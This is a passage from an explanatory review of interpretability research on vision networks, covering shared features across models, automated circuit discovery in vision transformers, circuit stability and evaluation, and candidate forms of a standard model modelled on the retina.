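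Typically about 50 shared concepts remained, including the colour red, contours, hands and noses. When the researchers used the matched units to guide a generator as it reproduced 5,000 photographs, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of accuracy, rose from 13.99 to 15.42. The matches evidently carry usable information about an image, though the gain is modest. Fifty concepts is also few for networks with many thousands of units, even given the strict requirement that a concept appear in several very different models.

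Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, examined how the number of matches changes as networks grow. They used 50,000 generated images and a stricter rule, under which each neuron had to be the other's single best match. In vision transformers with between 80 million and 5 billion parameters, the number of matched neurons R grew with the total number of neurons x as

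R = c·x^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. Networks at the top of this range had about 15 times as many neurons as those at the bottom, 600,000 against 40,000. By this formula, they would have between four and seven times as many matched neurons. The matched share would therefore shrink to somewhere between 26 and 44 per cent of its earlier value.

The rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons could be each other's best match without being much alike. But untrained networks produced very few matches, and the number of matches did not rise steadily with network size, so the trend must come from what the networks learn. The trend also persisted when the researchers counted only neurons that recurred in more than two families of models.

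Dravid and colleagues attribute the falling share to superposition. In their mathematical model, the most useful features each get their own neuron, and these neurons look alike in every network. The many less useful features share neurons, in mixtures that differ from network to network. As networks grow, more features get their own neuron, but the number of mixed features grows faster. The model predicts that matched neurons become more selective as networks grow while the others stay mixed, and the researchers found this in both vision and language models.

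If they are right, counting matched neurons underestimates how much two networks share, because it misses shared features that have no neuron of their own. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adapts sparse autoencoders to look for such features across different vision models. A list of these shared features would probably be longer than a list of matched neurons, but it could also vary between training runs, since the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn can differ from run to run even on a single network.

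The two searches for matching neurons allowed a unit to match a partner at any depth, so their totals do not show where in a network agreement is highest. Agreement is clearest in the first layer, which researchers widely accept learns Gabor filters when a network is trained on photographs. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors appear shortly after it. For later layers, the examples in *Rosetta Neurons* show that some recognisable object parts recur, but not what fraction of all features they make up.

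### Filter shapes that recur

Both searches compared activity, not weights, but there is also some evidence of agreement in the weights. *CNN Filter DB* (2022) reports that most networks retrained from different starting weights end up with very similar distributions of three-by-three filters. This agreement is weak, because two networks can have the same distribution of filters and connect them differently.

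The agreement is more striking in networks that split each convolution into two steps. The first, depthwise step applies one small spatial filter to each map separately, and the second mixes the maps at each position. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) builds on earlier work which found that millions of trained depthwise filters fell into a few classes, regardless of the layer, the network's design or the training images. The classes resemble a Gaussian (a smooth round blob) and its derivatives. A first derivative is positive on one side and negative on the other, so it responds to an edge. The network ConvNeXt performed almost as well when researchers replaced its learned filters with idealised versions of these shapes.

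A shared model could therefore describe the spatial half of the wiring in such networks very briefly. The other half, which maps combine with which, is harder to describe. Explaining curve detectors required knowing both the arc-shaped pattern of weights and which early unit fed which later one. In these networks, the second step determines those connections, and they cannot be inferred from the recurring shapes. The same few shapes also occur at every depth, so they cannot explain why one layer detects edges and another detects dog heads.

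### Squeezing an image through a few units

Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, gave a reason for some features to recur. They asked why ganglion cells have round, centre-surround receptive fields while many V1 neurons prefer edges at a particular angle. They trained convolutional networks to sort small grey photographs into ten categories, with the first two layers representing the retina and the later ones the visual areas of the brain. Every convolutional layer had 32 filters except the second, the retina's output, where they tried 32, 4, 2 and 1. The low numbers imitate the optic nerve, which has far fewer fibres than V1 has neurons.

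The second layer developed mostly oriented receptive fields when it had 32 filters, but centre-surround fields when it had four or fewer. With four or fewer, oriented fields appeared a layer later, as in the brain. The researchers trained the networks only on the task, not on neural recordings.

They confirmed the difference by dividing each receptive field's response to a bar at its preferred angle by its response to a bar at right angles to that. A perfectly round field scores 1. The table gives averages for networks with a single filter at the retina's output.

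| Receptive fields | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Retina's output | 1.56 |
| First layer after the retina | 3.05 |
| Second layer after the retina | 2.57 |
| Random noise patterns, for comparison | 1.97 |

Random patterns score well above 1 because an irregular patch favours some angle by chance. The retinal fields were therefore rounder than random patterns.

Lindsey and colleagues also examined the wiring. An edge-detecting unit got its input mainly from centre-surround units lined up along the edge, with positive weights from units of the same polarity and negative weights from units of the opposite polarity. Hubel and Wiesel had proposed a similar arrangement for V1. The oriented pattern in the weights appeared across networks trained from different random starting points. This is better evidence of recurring wiring than matched activity is, though it comes from small networks of a single design.

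Several variations support the idea that the bottleneck is the cause. When the researchers added a second narrow layer, to represent the thalamus, centre-surround fields appeared in both narrow layers and oriented fields in the next. In another version, they let every position in the retina learn its own filter, which limited the number of neurons but not the number of types. Centre-surround fields still formed and fell into two clusters, ON and OFF. The only exception was networks with no convolutional layers after the retina, where the shapes of the fields varied from run to run.

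So a shared constraint can produce a shared solution in networks that have no common ancestor. Inferring the constraint from the solution is riskier. Yan Karklin and Eero Simoncelli had earlier obtained centre-surround fields without an object-recognition task, by encoding noisy images efficiently with a penalty on firing. When Lindsey and colleagues added noise and a penalty on activity to their networks that had no bottleneck, the fields stayed oriented.

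The experiments also showed that universality has limits. Networks trained on the same task with the same photographs learned different features in the same layer only because one had fewer filters there. The simulated retina's output also depended on the number of later layers. When there were few, the output was strongly nonlinear and already helped to separate the categories. It became closer to a linear copy of the image as layers were added, and in the deepest networks with one output filter, a linear model explained about 90 per cent of its variance. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that animals with a smaller visual cortex should therefore have more nonlinear retinas, but they acknowledge exceptions such as the parasol cells of primates.

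All vertebrates have to send visual signals through an optic nerve, whereas engineers can make a network's layers as wide as they like. A shared model of vision networks might therefore have to treat width and depth as parameters, and predict from a network's design which features it will learn. Meister similarly uses one equation with different settings for each species, though his settings describe a circuit and do not predict how it forms.

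da Costa, Kornemann and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional neural networks develop major organizational principles of early visual cortex*, studied another constraint that networks can share with the eye. They resampled photographs as the primate retina does, densely at the centre and sparsely towards the edge, before a network processed them. Receptive fields in the network then grew with distance from the centre. In the layer that represented V4, they widened by 0.23 degrees per degree of distance, compared with 0.20 in monkeys. In the layer for V1, the figure was 0.07, compared with 0.04. The match is less surprising than the one in Lindsey and colleagues' networks, because a filter of fixed size automatically covers more of the scene where the samples lie further apart. The network did not have to learn this property.

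### High-low frequency detectors in the mouse

A researcher might have guessed in advance that vision networks would have curve detectors, but not high-low frequency detectors. These units in the early layers of InceptionV1 respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail (high spatial frequencies) and the other side contains only gradual changes. Like curve detectors, they come in families that cover different orientations. Olah and colleagues think they help the network find the edge of an object, especially when the background is out of focus.

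Some neuroscientists told Olah and colleagues that brains might contain such detectors. Olah and colleagues would count it as extremely strong evidence for universality if artificial networks predicted a previously unknown feature that researchers then found in an animal.

Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues described something similar in mouse V1 in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026). They recorded neurons while mice viewed 5,100 photographs, and trained convolutional networks to predict the responses. For each neuron, they used the networks to generate 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but were each predicted to produce at least 85 per cent of the neuron's strongest response. They then showed images of this kind to the same mice. Across 500 neurons, the real responses averaged 75 per cent of the response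 to the best single image, not far below the prediction.

Many of the neurons had receptive fields in which one part required a fixed pattern and the other responded to any section of a certain texture, so shifting the texture had little effect on the response. To test this description, the researchers built new images from a fixed pattern and a shifting texture. These produced 86 per cent of the response to the original set, whereas images made entirely of shifting texture produced 31 per cent.

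In about 77 per cent of neurons, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part did, while the reverse was true in about 5 per cent. The researchers also took photographs of birds, replaced the objects and backgrounds with striped patterns, and ran the resulting images through their model. Nearly all the model neurons responded best to an image that contained a boundary. For 39 per cent, the best boundary was a difference in spatial frequency alone, and for another 38 per cent, a difference in both frequency and orientation. Most simulated simple and complex cells instead preferred a single uniform pattern.

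Ding and colleagues write that this arrangement closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors of artificial networks. The resemblance is good evidence for the 2020 suggestion, especially because the researchers derived the images from the recordings rather than from a template of such a detector. They also got similar images from a model with a different architecture, which makes it less likely that the two-part structure came from the convolutional network they used as a stand-in for the mouse.

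The evidence still falls short of the confirmed prediction that Olah and colleagues had in mind. The mouse neurons are defined by having one part of the receptive field that tolerates shifts and another that does not. The two parts also tend to differ in frequency, but in some neurons they don't. The researchers tested the two-part structure in living mice, but tested the preference for boundaries only in the model. Researchers could make a more direct comparison by correlating the responses of mouse neurons and InceptionV1 units to the same images, as in the searches for matching neurons.

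The wiring remains largely unknown. Ding and colleagues used a map of synapses in mouse cortex to examine 706 connected pairs of V1 neurons. The receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation in the image than the sending one, by an average of 0.16 on their scale, compared with 0.14 for pairs that ran close together without connecting. This fits the idea that neurons build tolerance in stages, as layers of a convolutional network do. But the pairs came from only 19 sending neurons, and the analysis does not show how a neuron acquires a receptive field with two parts, or whether InceptionV1 builds its detectors the same way.

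## Whether discovered circuits are stable and predictive

Tracing one family of curve detectors by hand took months, so researchers have written programs that search for circuits automatically. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced an influential program for language models, which others have since adapted to vision transformers. Specialists could use such circuits as a baseline only if different laboratories found the same ones and the circuits predicted how the network responds to images not used in the search.

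### How a program finds a circuit

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, treat a vision transformer as a graph. Its nodes are the attention heads and the small networks of ordinary units in each block, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its output. Each node adds its output to a running total, so a researcher can replace one node's contribution to a later node without changing the others. To keep the graph small, the researchers gave all the heads in a block one shared entry point. ViT-B, a standard model with 12 blocks of 12 heads, then has about 2,000 edges.

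The search needs two versions of every image. In the clean version, the object is present. In the altered version, software has cut the object out and filled the hole with plausible background. The program runs the network on both versions and then on a mixture, in which edges inside the candidate circuit carry signals from the clean image and all other edges carry signals from the altered one. Researchers call this activation patching. The input to node v is

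inᵥ = Σᵤ [iᵤᵥ rᵤ(x) + (1 − iᵤᵥ) rᵤ(x̃)]

Here rᵤ(x) is what node u contributes for the clean image x, rᵤ(x̃) is what it contributes for the altered image x̃, and iᵤᵥ is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 otherwise.

Suppose three nodes contribute 5, 2 and 1 for a picture of a zebra, and 1, 2 and 0 when the zebra is removed. The totals are 8 and 3. A circuit with only the first edge leaves the other two at their values without the zebra, which gives 5 + 2 + 0 = 7, so it keeps four of the five units that the zebra adds. The second edge contributes more than the third, but including it makes no difference because it carries 2 either way.

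The program starts with every edge in the circuit and tests them one at a time. If patching an edge changes the score for the correct class by less than a threshold, the program removes that edge permanently. The researchers set the threshold separately for each class so that the finished circuit kept more than 80 per cent of the network's performance.

They measured faithfulness as the share of a class's images that the network still labels correctly using only the circuit. On ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10 per cent of the edges, or about 200, were almost perfectly accurate. The best rival method, which estimates each edge's importance from gradients, needed roughly ten times as many edges for similar accuracy.

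The other 90 per cent of the edges stay active, however, and carry everything the network computes from the background. Each edge also carries a whole vector between large components, so a list of 200 edges shows where information about zebras travels but not what the network does with it, whereas the weights of the curve detectors showed both.

### Different images, different circuits

To test how repeatable the circuits are, Żukowska and colleagues searched for a circuit 20 times per class, each time using a different set of 128 images that the network labelled correctly. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number found in either. Typical values for one class were between 0.6 and 0.8.

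Two circuits of 100 edges with a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 share 75 edges (75 of the 125 distinct edges in the two circuits). At 0.8, they share about 89. Two random selections of 100 edges from 1,000 would share only about ten, so the agreement is far above chance. About a third of the edges appeared in at least 90 per cent of runs. Edges that start at attention heads were much less reliable than the others.

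Żukowska and colleagues think the variation reflects real redundancy. They argue that if several overlapping sets of edges can do the same job, we should expect a search to produce a distribution of plausible circuits rather than a single true one. A less favorable explanation is that the method has too little information to identify one circuit, so the edges it keeps depend on chance features of the sample.

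These explanations can both be true. Suppose a node's output depends on the larger of two signals, a and b, which are equal for zebras. If the program tests a first, patching it changes nothing, because b still determines the output. The program therefore removes a and then has to keep b. If it tests b first, it keeps a. Each circuit describes only half of a real redundancy, and the correct description is "a or b". A table of how often each edge appears would not reveal this unless one also noticed that the two edges rarely appear together.

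### When many circuits fit equally well

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether circuits are identifiable in this sense. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and checked every possible subnetwork.

A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either. Both methods always give the same answers, through different intermediate steps.

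The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, yet 85 of its subnetworks computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each subnetwork, an average of 535.8 ways of assigning logical operations to the units fit their activity, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. The researchers then applied a stricter test to two candidate algorithms, looking for places in the network where changing the units' activity had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so this test did not identify a single explanation either.

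A network this simple may have much more spare capacity than one that has to recognise a thousand categories. In support of this, the number of explanations fell as Méloux and colleagues trained networks on more logical operations at once, although there was no clear decline beyond four operations. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. That task is still easy, so it is unclear how bad the problem is in a model like ViT-B.

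Méloux and colleagues point out that predicting or controlling a network may not require a unique explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities and make identical predictions. But physicists know how to translate between the two, and specialists who favoured different circuits would need to know how to translate between those circuits before they could share a baseline.

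Researchers have also proposed different circuits for the retina's omitted stimulus response, but an anatomist can sometimes rule one out because its connections do not exist. The same check cannot rule out any of the 85 circuits in the XOR network, because all of them exist. Larger models also lack a set of known correct circuits to compare against. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tested its program against circuits that people had found by hand, and noted that these probably included unnecessary edges and missed more important ones.

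### Separating noise from real variety

The circuit a search finds can change from sample to sample even if the true circuit is identifiable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) distinguishes problems that would persist with unlimited data from those that more data or a better method could fix. Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits in three small language models, resampling the prompts 100 times, and found an average overlap between circuits of 0.561. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Most of the vision circuits would fall below that, but the comparison is loose because Żukowska and colleagues drew new images each time instead of resampling one set.

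Some of the instability comes from the methods. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a flaw in the gradient method that Żukowska and colleagues used as their strongest baseline. The method scores edges with integrated gradients, which Tanaka and colleagues also used to analyze a retina network. Suppose the altered input gradually turns into the clean one. During the first half of the change, an edge's activity stays at 0 and its influence on the output is 4. During the second half, its activity rises to 1 and its influence is 0. The method multiplies the total change in activity by the average influence, giving a score of 1 × 2 = 2, although the edge never affected the output. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the change in each step by the influence in that step, which gives 4 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. With this correction, circuits found from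 different samples overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

A second source of variation remained after the correction. When Wu and colleagues worded the same grammatical task in different ways, the language model GPT-2 small used different circuits. The wordings fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group had almost no overlap with the circuits for the other. More data cannot merge these into one circuit, and an average over both groups would not describe the circuits of either group.

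Something similar seems to happen in vision transformers. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how CLIP and DINO recognise abstract concepts in icons, such as anger in a picture of a red face and flames. The circuits usually ran from colours and simple shapes through objects to the concept. For icons containing writing, they ran through text features instead, so a single "circuit for anger" would mix two different routes.

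For the class circuits in ViT-B, the best clue is that overlap rose steadily as Żukowska and colleagues increased the sample from 8 images to 128, which means at least part of the variation is sampling noise. They did not go beyond 128, so we do not know whether the overlap would approach 1 or level off. A more direct test of redundancy would be to disable two edges that seem to replace each other across runs. If they are substitutes, disabling both should do much more damage than disabling either one alone.

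### A vote among subsamples

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to remove the instability by taking a vote. Their main vision experiments use ResNet-101, a convolutional network, and their circuits consist of filters rather than edges, drawn from 3,840 candidates. An ordinary search ranks the filters in each of four layers by their relevance to a class and keeps a fixed share.

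Anani and colleagues ran this search 1,000 times for each class. Before each run they deleted each image with probability 0.6, which left about 20 of the 50. A filter entered the final circuit only if more than 95 per cent of the runs had selected it. They marked a filter as reliably out if more than 95 per cent had rejected it, and they also left the undecided filters out of the circuit.

This procedure comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let p be the deletion probability and τ the share of votes required, and suppose someone changes r of the images. With probability pʳ, a random subsample contains none of the changed images, so the change cannot affect that run. It can therefore move a filter's share of the vote by at most 1 − pʳ. A filter that starts above τ will keep a majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half. Solving for r gives the largest number of changes the vote can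 withstand, called the radius:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 ≈ 1.17, so the radius is 1. At worst, one changed image can lower a filter's share from 0.95 to 0.55, which is still a majority, but two could lower it to 0.31.

Anani and colleagues prove that a filter keeps its majority after an edit, but it needs 95 per cent to stay in the circuit, so an edit could still push it out. An edit could also push in an undecided filter, because those filters have no guarantee. The proof therefore establishes slightly less than the guarantee they describe, which is that the circuit stays the same.

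Even at full strength, the guarantee would cover adding, removing or replacing one image in 50. Żukowska and colleagues ran a far harder test, replacing all 128 images between runs. Anani and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.973 when they repeated their procedure with new random deletions, but they used the same 50 images each time. With 1,000 images per class, they increased the radius to 59, about 6 per cent of the images, and the circuits were still more accurate than ordinary ones.

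Stability is also no evidence that a circuit is correct. A program that returned the same 100 filters whatever images it received would have an unlimited radius, even if they were the wrong filters. The vote could also remove components that belong in the circuit. If a search kept one of two interchangeable components in half the runs and the other in the rest, neither would reach 95 per cent, and the final circuit would lack both.

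Even so, the reported gains are large. On ImageNet photographs, ordinary circuits reached their best accuracy, 83 per cent, with 70 per cent of the filters. Certified circuits reached 95 per cent with about 34 per cent. A simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did much worse, so the strict threshold matters. In the circuit for digital watches, the filters that passed the strict vote responded to watch faces, while many of the undecided ones responded to hands and wrists. On a vision transformer, though, certification changed the best accuracy by only about two percentage points.

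### A score that rewards a fixed answer

The circuit's score of 95 per cent is strange for a circuit that is supposed to explain the network, because the full ResNet-101 labels only 78 per cent of the same images correctly. A circuit that reproduced the network's behaviour would repeat its mistakes and also score 78 per cent. The circuit and the network must therefore disagree on at least 17 per cent of the images.

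The reason may be how Anani and colleagues calculate accuracy. They test the crocodile circuit only on crocodiles, the watch circuit only on watches, and so on, then average the results. The crocodile circuit would score 100 per cent even if it labelled every image "crocodile".

Removing filters can push a network in that direction. Suppose a photograph of a crocodile scores 5 for crocodile and 6 for lizard, so the network calls it a lizard. A circuit leaves out filters that had added 1 to the crocodile score and 4 to the lizard score. The scores are now 4 and 2, so the circuit correctly calls it a crocodile. But a photograph of a lizard that scored 4 for crocodile and 6 for lizard now scores 3 and 2, so the circuit calls that a crocodile too. The test counts the improvement on the crocodile photograph but does not measure the new mistake on the lizard. Anani and colleagues say that larger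 circuits lose accuracy because they include competing features.

The same circuits also did well on four other collections of images.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Objects in unusual contexts and poses | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |
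| Objects from outside ImageNet's categories | 81% | 93% | 98% |

Anani and colleagues take these results as evidence that certified circuits capture the concept itself. The last row suggests another explanation, which is that the circuits are biased towards their own class. The paper describes the images in that row as showing objects that belong to none of ImageNet's categories, so no category the network can name is correct. Yet the circuits gave the answer that counted as right 98 per cent of the time, as one would expect if they were biased.

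It does not prove that they are biased, and the filters for watch faces suggest that they contain real information about the class. A simple test would be to show the crocodile circuit and the full network pictures of lizards, logs and everything else, and compare how often each classifies them as crocodiles. Anani and colleagues do not report this test in the main text or the appendices.

Żukowska and colleagues also score a class circuit only on images of its class. Their circuits cannot beat the full network, because the study uses only images the network classifies correctly, but a circuit that always named the same class would still get a perfect score on that class. They do show that random sets of edges perform badly, so small size alone does not explain the circuits' performance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing a finding against explicit alternatives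 of this kind. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found responses to social scenes in a dead fish, and the paper warns that interpretability methods can produce equally plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

In an appendix, Żukowska and colleagues come closer to testing specificity. They merged the circuits for two classes and found that the merged circuit could distinguish images of the two classes without further training. This would be impossible if each circuit favored its own class regardless of the image, so at least one must respond to the image's content. But the ten categories in the test, such as churches and golf balls, are easy to distinguish. The test also used only merged circuits, so it does not show how often the church circuit alone would classify a golf ball as a church.

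Other measures of faithfulness avoid part of the problem. Kim and colleagues, who traced circuits of features in three vision transformers, compare a circuit C with the full model G and with an empty circuit ∅, in which every feature has its typical value:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the score for the target class minus the average score for all classes. If m is 10 for the full model, 2 for the empty circuit and 9 for the circuit, then f = 7/8. Subtracting the empty circuit's score removes any advantage the target class gets from replacing the features. On 1,500 random ImageNet images, Kim and colleagues' circuits in the standard transformer had an average f of 94 per cent across a range of sizes, compared with 30 per cent for random circuits.

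A circuit that scored 12 in this example would have an f of 1.25. Kim and colleagues cap such values at 1, so they count a circuit that overshoots the model as perfect. Wu and colleagues use the distance from 1, which gives an error of 0.25. Their error can become extreme when the full model's effect is small. If the model's score changes by 0.02 and the circuit's by 0.06, f is 3 and the error is 2, although the two changes differ by only 0.04.

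Kim and colleagues also tested removing the circuit while keeping everything else. This eliminated nearly all of the class's score, but removing a random circuit eliminated 78 per cent of it, so the test hardly separates good circuits from bad ones. A third test checked whether disabling features in the circuit reduced the activity of later features in it. The average reduction was 55 per cent, compared with 36 per cent in random circuits. These tests are more informative together than alone, but they all concern the target class, and none measures how often a circuit would wrongly predict that class.

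### Predicting something new

Retina researchers often test a model on a kind of stimulus that they did not use to fit it. They include stimuli that silence the cell, so a model that always predicted strong firing would fail the test.

The tests on blurred and unusual photographs follow the first half of this practice but not the second, because Anani and colleagues found the circuits on ordinary photographs and did not adjust them. Their experiments with GPT-2 small come closer to following both halves. They found circuits on 100 prompts per task and tested them on new ones. In one task, the model has to name the person who receives a gift, and the right name changes from prompt to prompt, so a fixed answer would fail. On new prompts of the original kind, certified circuits answered every question correctly in all three tasks, with 38 to 75 per cent fewer edges than ordinary circuits needed.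 This is better evidence for the voting method than the larger gains on images.

An intervention can also test a circuit's predictions. CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks. If the word "orange" is written across a photograph of something else, the model may label it an orange. Żukowska and colleagues searched for the edges that carry this effect, then suppressed the activity associated with the writing at the nodes that feed those edges. With large text, the attacks' success rate fell from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent, and accuracy on the attacked images rose from 34.7 to 50.0 per cent.

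The researchers chose an intervention strong enough to cut the attacks' success rate by 90 per cent, so the size of that fall is not a finding. The small loss of accuracy on clean images, from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent, is more informative. When the text ran along the border, accuracy fell further, from 57.1 to 49.9 per cent. Suppressing the same number of edges outside the circuit did not reduce the attacks until the model's general performance had badly deteriorated. This is good evidence that the circuit is where the written word influences the answer.

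A second experiment gave a less clear-cut result. When someone adds words for weapons to the captions of harmless images, CLIP sometimes matches the images to the altered captions. Suppressing the circuits for three kinds of gun reduced these errors from 11.7 per cent to about 5 per cent, but suppressing random edges instead also reduced them, to about 9 per cent. So roughly 40 per cent of the improvement did not depend on finding the right circuit.

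## What a shared model of vision networks could consist of

Anyone who downloads InceptionV1 gets its exact equation and all of its several million weights, and can use them to compute how any unit responds to any image. Carandini and colleagues wanted to predict the visual system's responses to arbitrary stimuli, and by that test the network is already a perfect model of itself. A shorter model written by specialists would almost certainly be less accurate, so it would have to be useful for some other reason.

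### Exact equations and useful models

Meister places models of the retina on a scale from simple to detailed. In the simplest, each ganglion cell signals the amount of light in a circular patch. The most detailed would simulate membranes, receptors, channels and the sites where neurons release transmitter. The standard model lies between these two. A trained network's file belongs at the detailed end, because it gives the right response for every image, but only when someone runs it.

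The retinal model seems useful because it is simpler than the retina, people can reason about it without running a simulation, and it can describe many cell types by changing its parameters. The first two reasons are only partly true.

The equations for the retina and for a convolutional network are both short, so the difference must lie in the numbers that go into them. The retina has about 12 types of bipolar cell and 40 types of ganglion cell, so the version of its equation without amacrine cells needs 12 kernels and at most 12 × 40 = 480 pairs of a weight function and a curve. Many of these pairs would be zero, because a ganglion cell that branches in one thin sublayer can reach only some bipolar types. That is a short list for a tissue with more than 100 million cells, but nobody has measured all of it, and amacrine cells would make it much longer.

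People can reason about a Y cell in their heads, since two rectified signals clearly cannot cancel, but they cannot do this for everything the model covers. Johnston and Lagnado, for example, needed a computer simulation to account for motion anticipation.

The best of the three reasons is that specialists know what changing each parameter does. Lowering the fraction *a* from 1 to 0 turns an X cell into a Y cell, and anyone who knows this also knows what to expect from a cell in between. A single weight in InceptionV1 rarely has an effect that is so easy to state. A standard model of a vision network would therefore have to replace the weights with a much smaller set of numbers whose effects specialists know. Such a model could be worth having even if it were considerably less accurate.

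### Three candidates

A shared model could take at least three forms, which differ in how much of a network they cover and how much they predict.

| Candidate | Scope | Evidence it needs | Chief obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of recurring features | All layers of many networks | The same features in independently trained networks, and a rule for when two entries are one | A list of features predicts few responses |
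| Parametric model of early convolutional layers | Edges, lines, curves and similar features | One formula that fits several families and several networks | Later features have no obvious parameters |
| Recurring wiring patterns | Potentially any network | Counts of each pattern, compared with counts in networks with shuffled weights | A pattern alone does not determine what a unit detects |

Olah and colleagues imagined the catalogue as a "periodic table of visual features". An element's place in the periodic table predicts its properties, and chemists used gaps in the table to predict undiscovered elements. The family of curve detectors has worked this way once, when gaps in the orientations it covered suggested missing detectors and Gorton found features to fill some of them. Most features don't belong to a family like this. If we know that a network has a detector for animal foreheads,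 we can predict little about its other detectors or how strongly this one will respond to a given photograph.

The entries would also depend on the size of the network. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes training versions of an updated InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. A catalogue would therefore have to be a tree, with a rule for how far a network of a given size divides each branch.

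Dravid and colleagues think that features that share neurons multiply fastest as networks grow. If so, a tree of neurons would leave out much of what a large network represents. Both accounts may be right, because Dravid and colleagues measured vision transformers and Cammarata's series consists of convolutional networks.

A parametric model would replace blocks of weights with formulas. The first layer is the easiest place to start, because networks trained on photographs learn Gabor filters there. A Gabor filter is a striped pattern that fades with distance from its centre:

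g(x, y) = A exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) cos(2πu/λ + φ)

Here u and v are the coordinates x and y rotated by the filter's angle θ. A is the strength, σ is the size, γ sets how elongated the patch is, λ is the width of one light-dark cycle, and φ shifts the stripes sideways. These six numbers could replace the 49 weights of a 7×7-pixel filter, and a person can picture what each one does.

The connections between families might shrink in the same way. The grid of weights between an early curve detector a and a later one b turns with their angles, so a single function F could approximate all the grids:

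w_ba(Δ) ≈ F(θ_a − θ_b, R_bΔ)

Δ is the offset between the two units, and R_b rotates it so that every later unit faces the same way. The weight depends on the offset, as in the retinal equation, and also on the difference between the two angles. If F also had a parameter for the curve's radius, increasing the radius would turn curve detectors into line detectors.

The program that Cammarata and colleagues wrote in 2021 to set the weights of their hand-built circuit is already a rough model of this kind. It generates about 50,000 parameters, but a reader only has to understand the program. To apply as widely as Meister's equation, a formula would have to produce other families of neurons, such as high-low frequency detectors, when its settings are changed, and fit networks other than InceptionV1.

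Such a model would cover only the early layers, because later layers detect things like dogs' heads, which nobody can describe with a short list of numbers. That may be acceptable, since the retinal model ends at the optic nerve and nobody expects it to explain how people recognise dogs. The shared model would also need changes for vision transformers, which do not apply fixed weights at every position.

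The third candidate would cover how units connect but not what they detect. Olah and colleagues borrowed the term "motif" from systems biology, where it means a recurring pattern in a complex network, such as the network of genes that regulate one another. They thought motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits, although researchers would first need to understand a good number of circuits.

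One of their motifs is "unioning over cases", the pattern in the dog-head circuit, where the pathways for two cases inhibit each other before their outputs combine. If L and R are the strengths of the two cases, and the inhibition is as strong as the excitation, the output is

max(0, L − R) + max(0, R − L) = |L − R|

This is 1 if only one case is present at strength 1, and 0 if both are. The real dog circuit is less exact, and Olah and colleagues say only that it has some properties of XOR. Still, whatever L and R stand for, the pattern predicts that equal evidence for both cases in the same place will tend to cancel. The Y cell's arithmetic is similar. When a grating reverses, one subunit receives *s* and the other −*s*, and their rectified outputs add up to |*s*|.

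A single case can easily look like a general pattern. Olah and colleagues also listed superposition as a motif, and their example was the car signal spread over dog units. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Olah in 2019, now thinks they misread it. They had thought the network stored the car signal there for later units to use, but Cammarata writes that no later unit uses the combination. Cammarata also never saw another such circuit. Networks can store features in superposition, as Chrisman and colleagues' toy network did with five features in two units. It is still unclear how much ordinary vision networks do this, and the car circuit is no longer clear evidence that they do.

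Of the three, the parametric model is most like the retinal one. Meister's equation gives the form of every circuit, and the list of cell types shows which sets of parameters occur. A formula for early vision would probably also need a catalogue of the families that networks learn. Wiring patterns seem more useful as a source of hypotheses about later layers, where no formula is available.

### Changing specimens

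Cat retinas did not change between 1966 and 1987 in any way that mattered to physiologists, so Enroth-Cugell could return to Y cells and refine the account of them. A trained network is even more constant, because its saved weights do not change, but researchers keep moving to new networks.

| Year | Study | Network | Parts of the circuit or description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Olah and colleagues | InceptionV1 | Neurons and weights |
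| 2024 | Gorton | InceptionV1 | Sparse autoencoder features |
| 2025 | Kim and colleagues | Three vision transformers | Sparse autoencoder features |
| 2025 | Chrisman and colleagues | MobileNetV3-small | Directions in the space of weights |
| 2026 | Anani and colleagues | ResNet-101 | Filters |
| 2026 | Chen and colleagues | CLIP, DINO and a supervised transformer | Transcoder features |
| 2026 | Żukowska and colleagues | ViT-B and OpenCLIP | Connections between large components |
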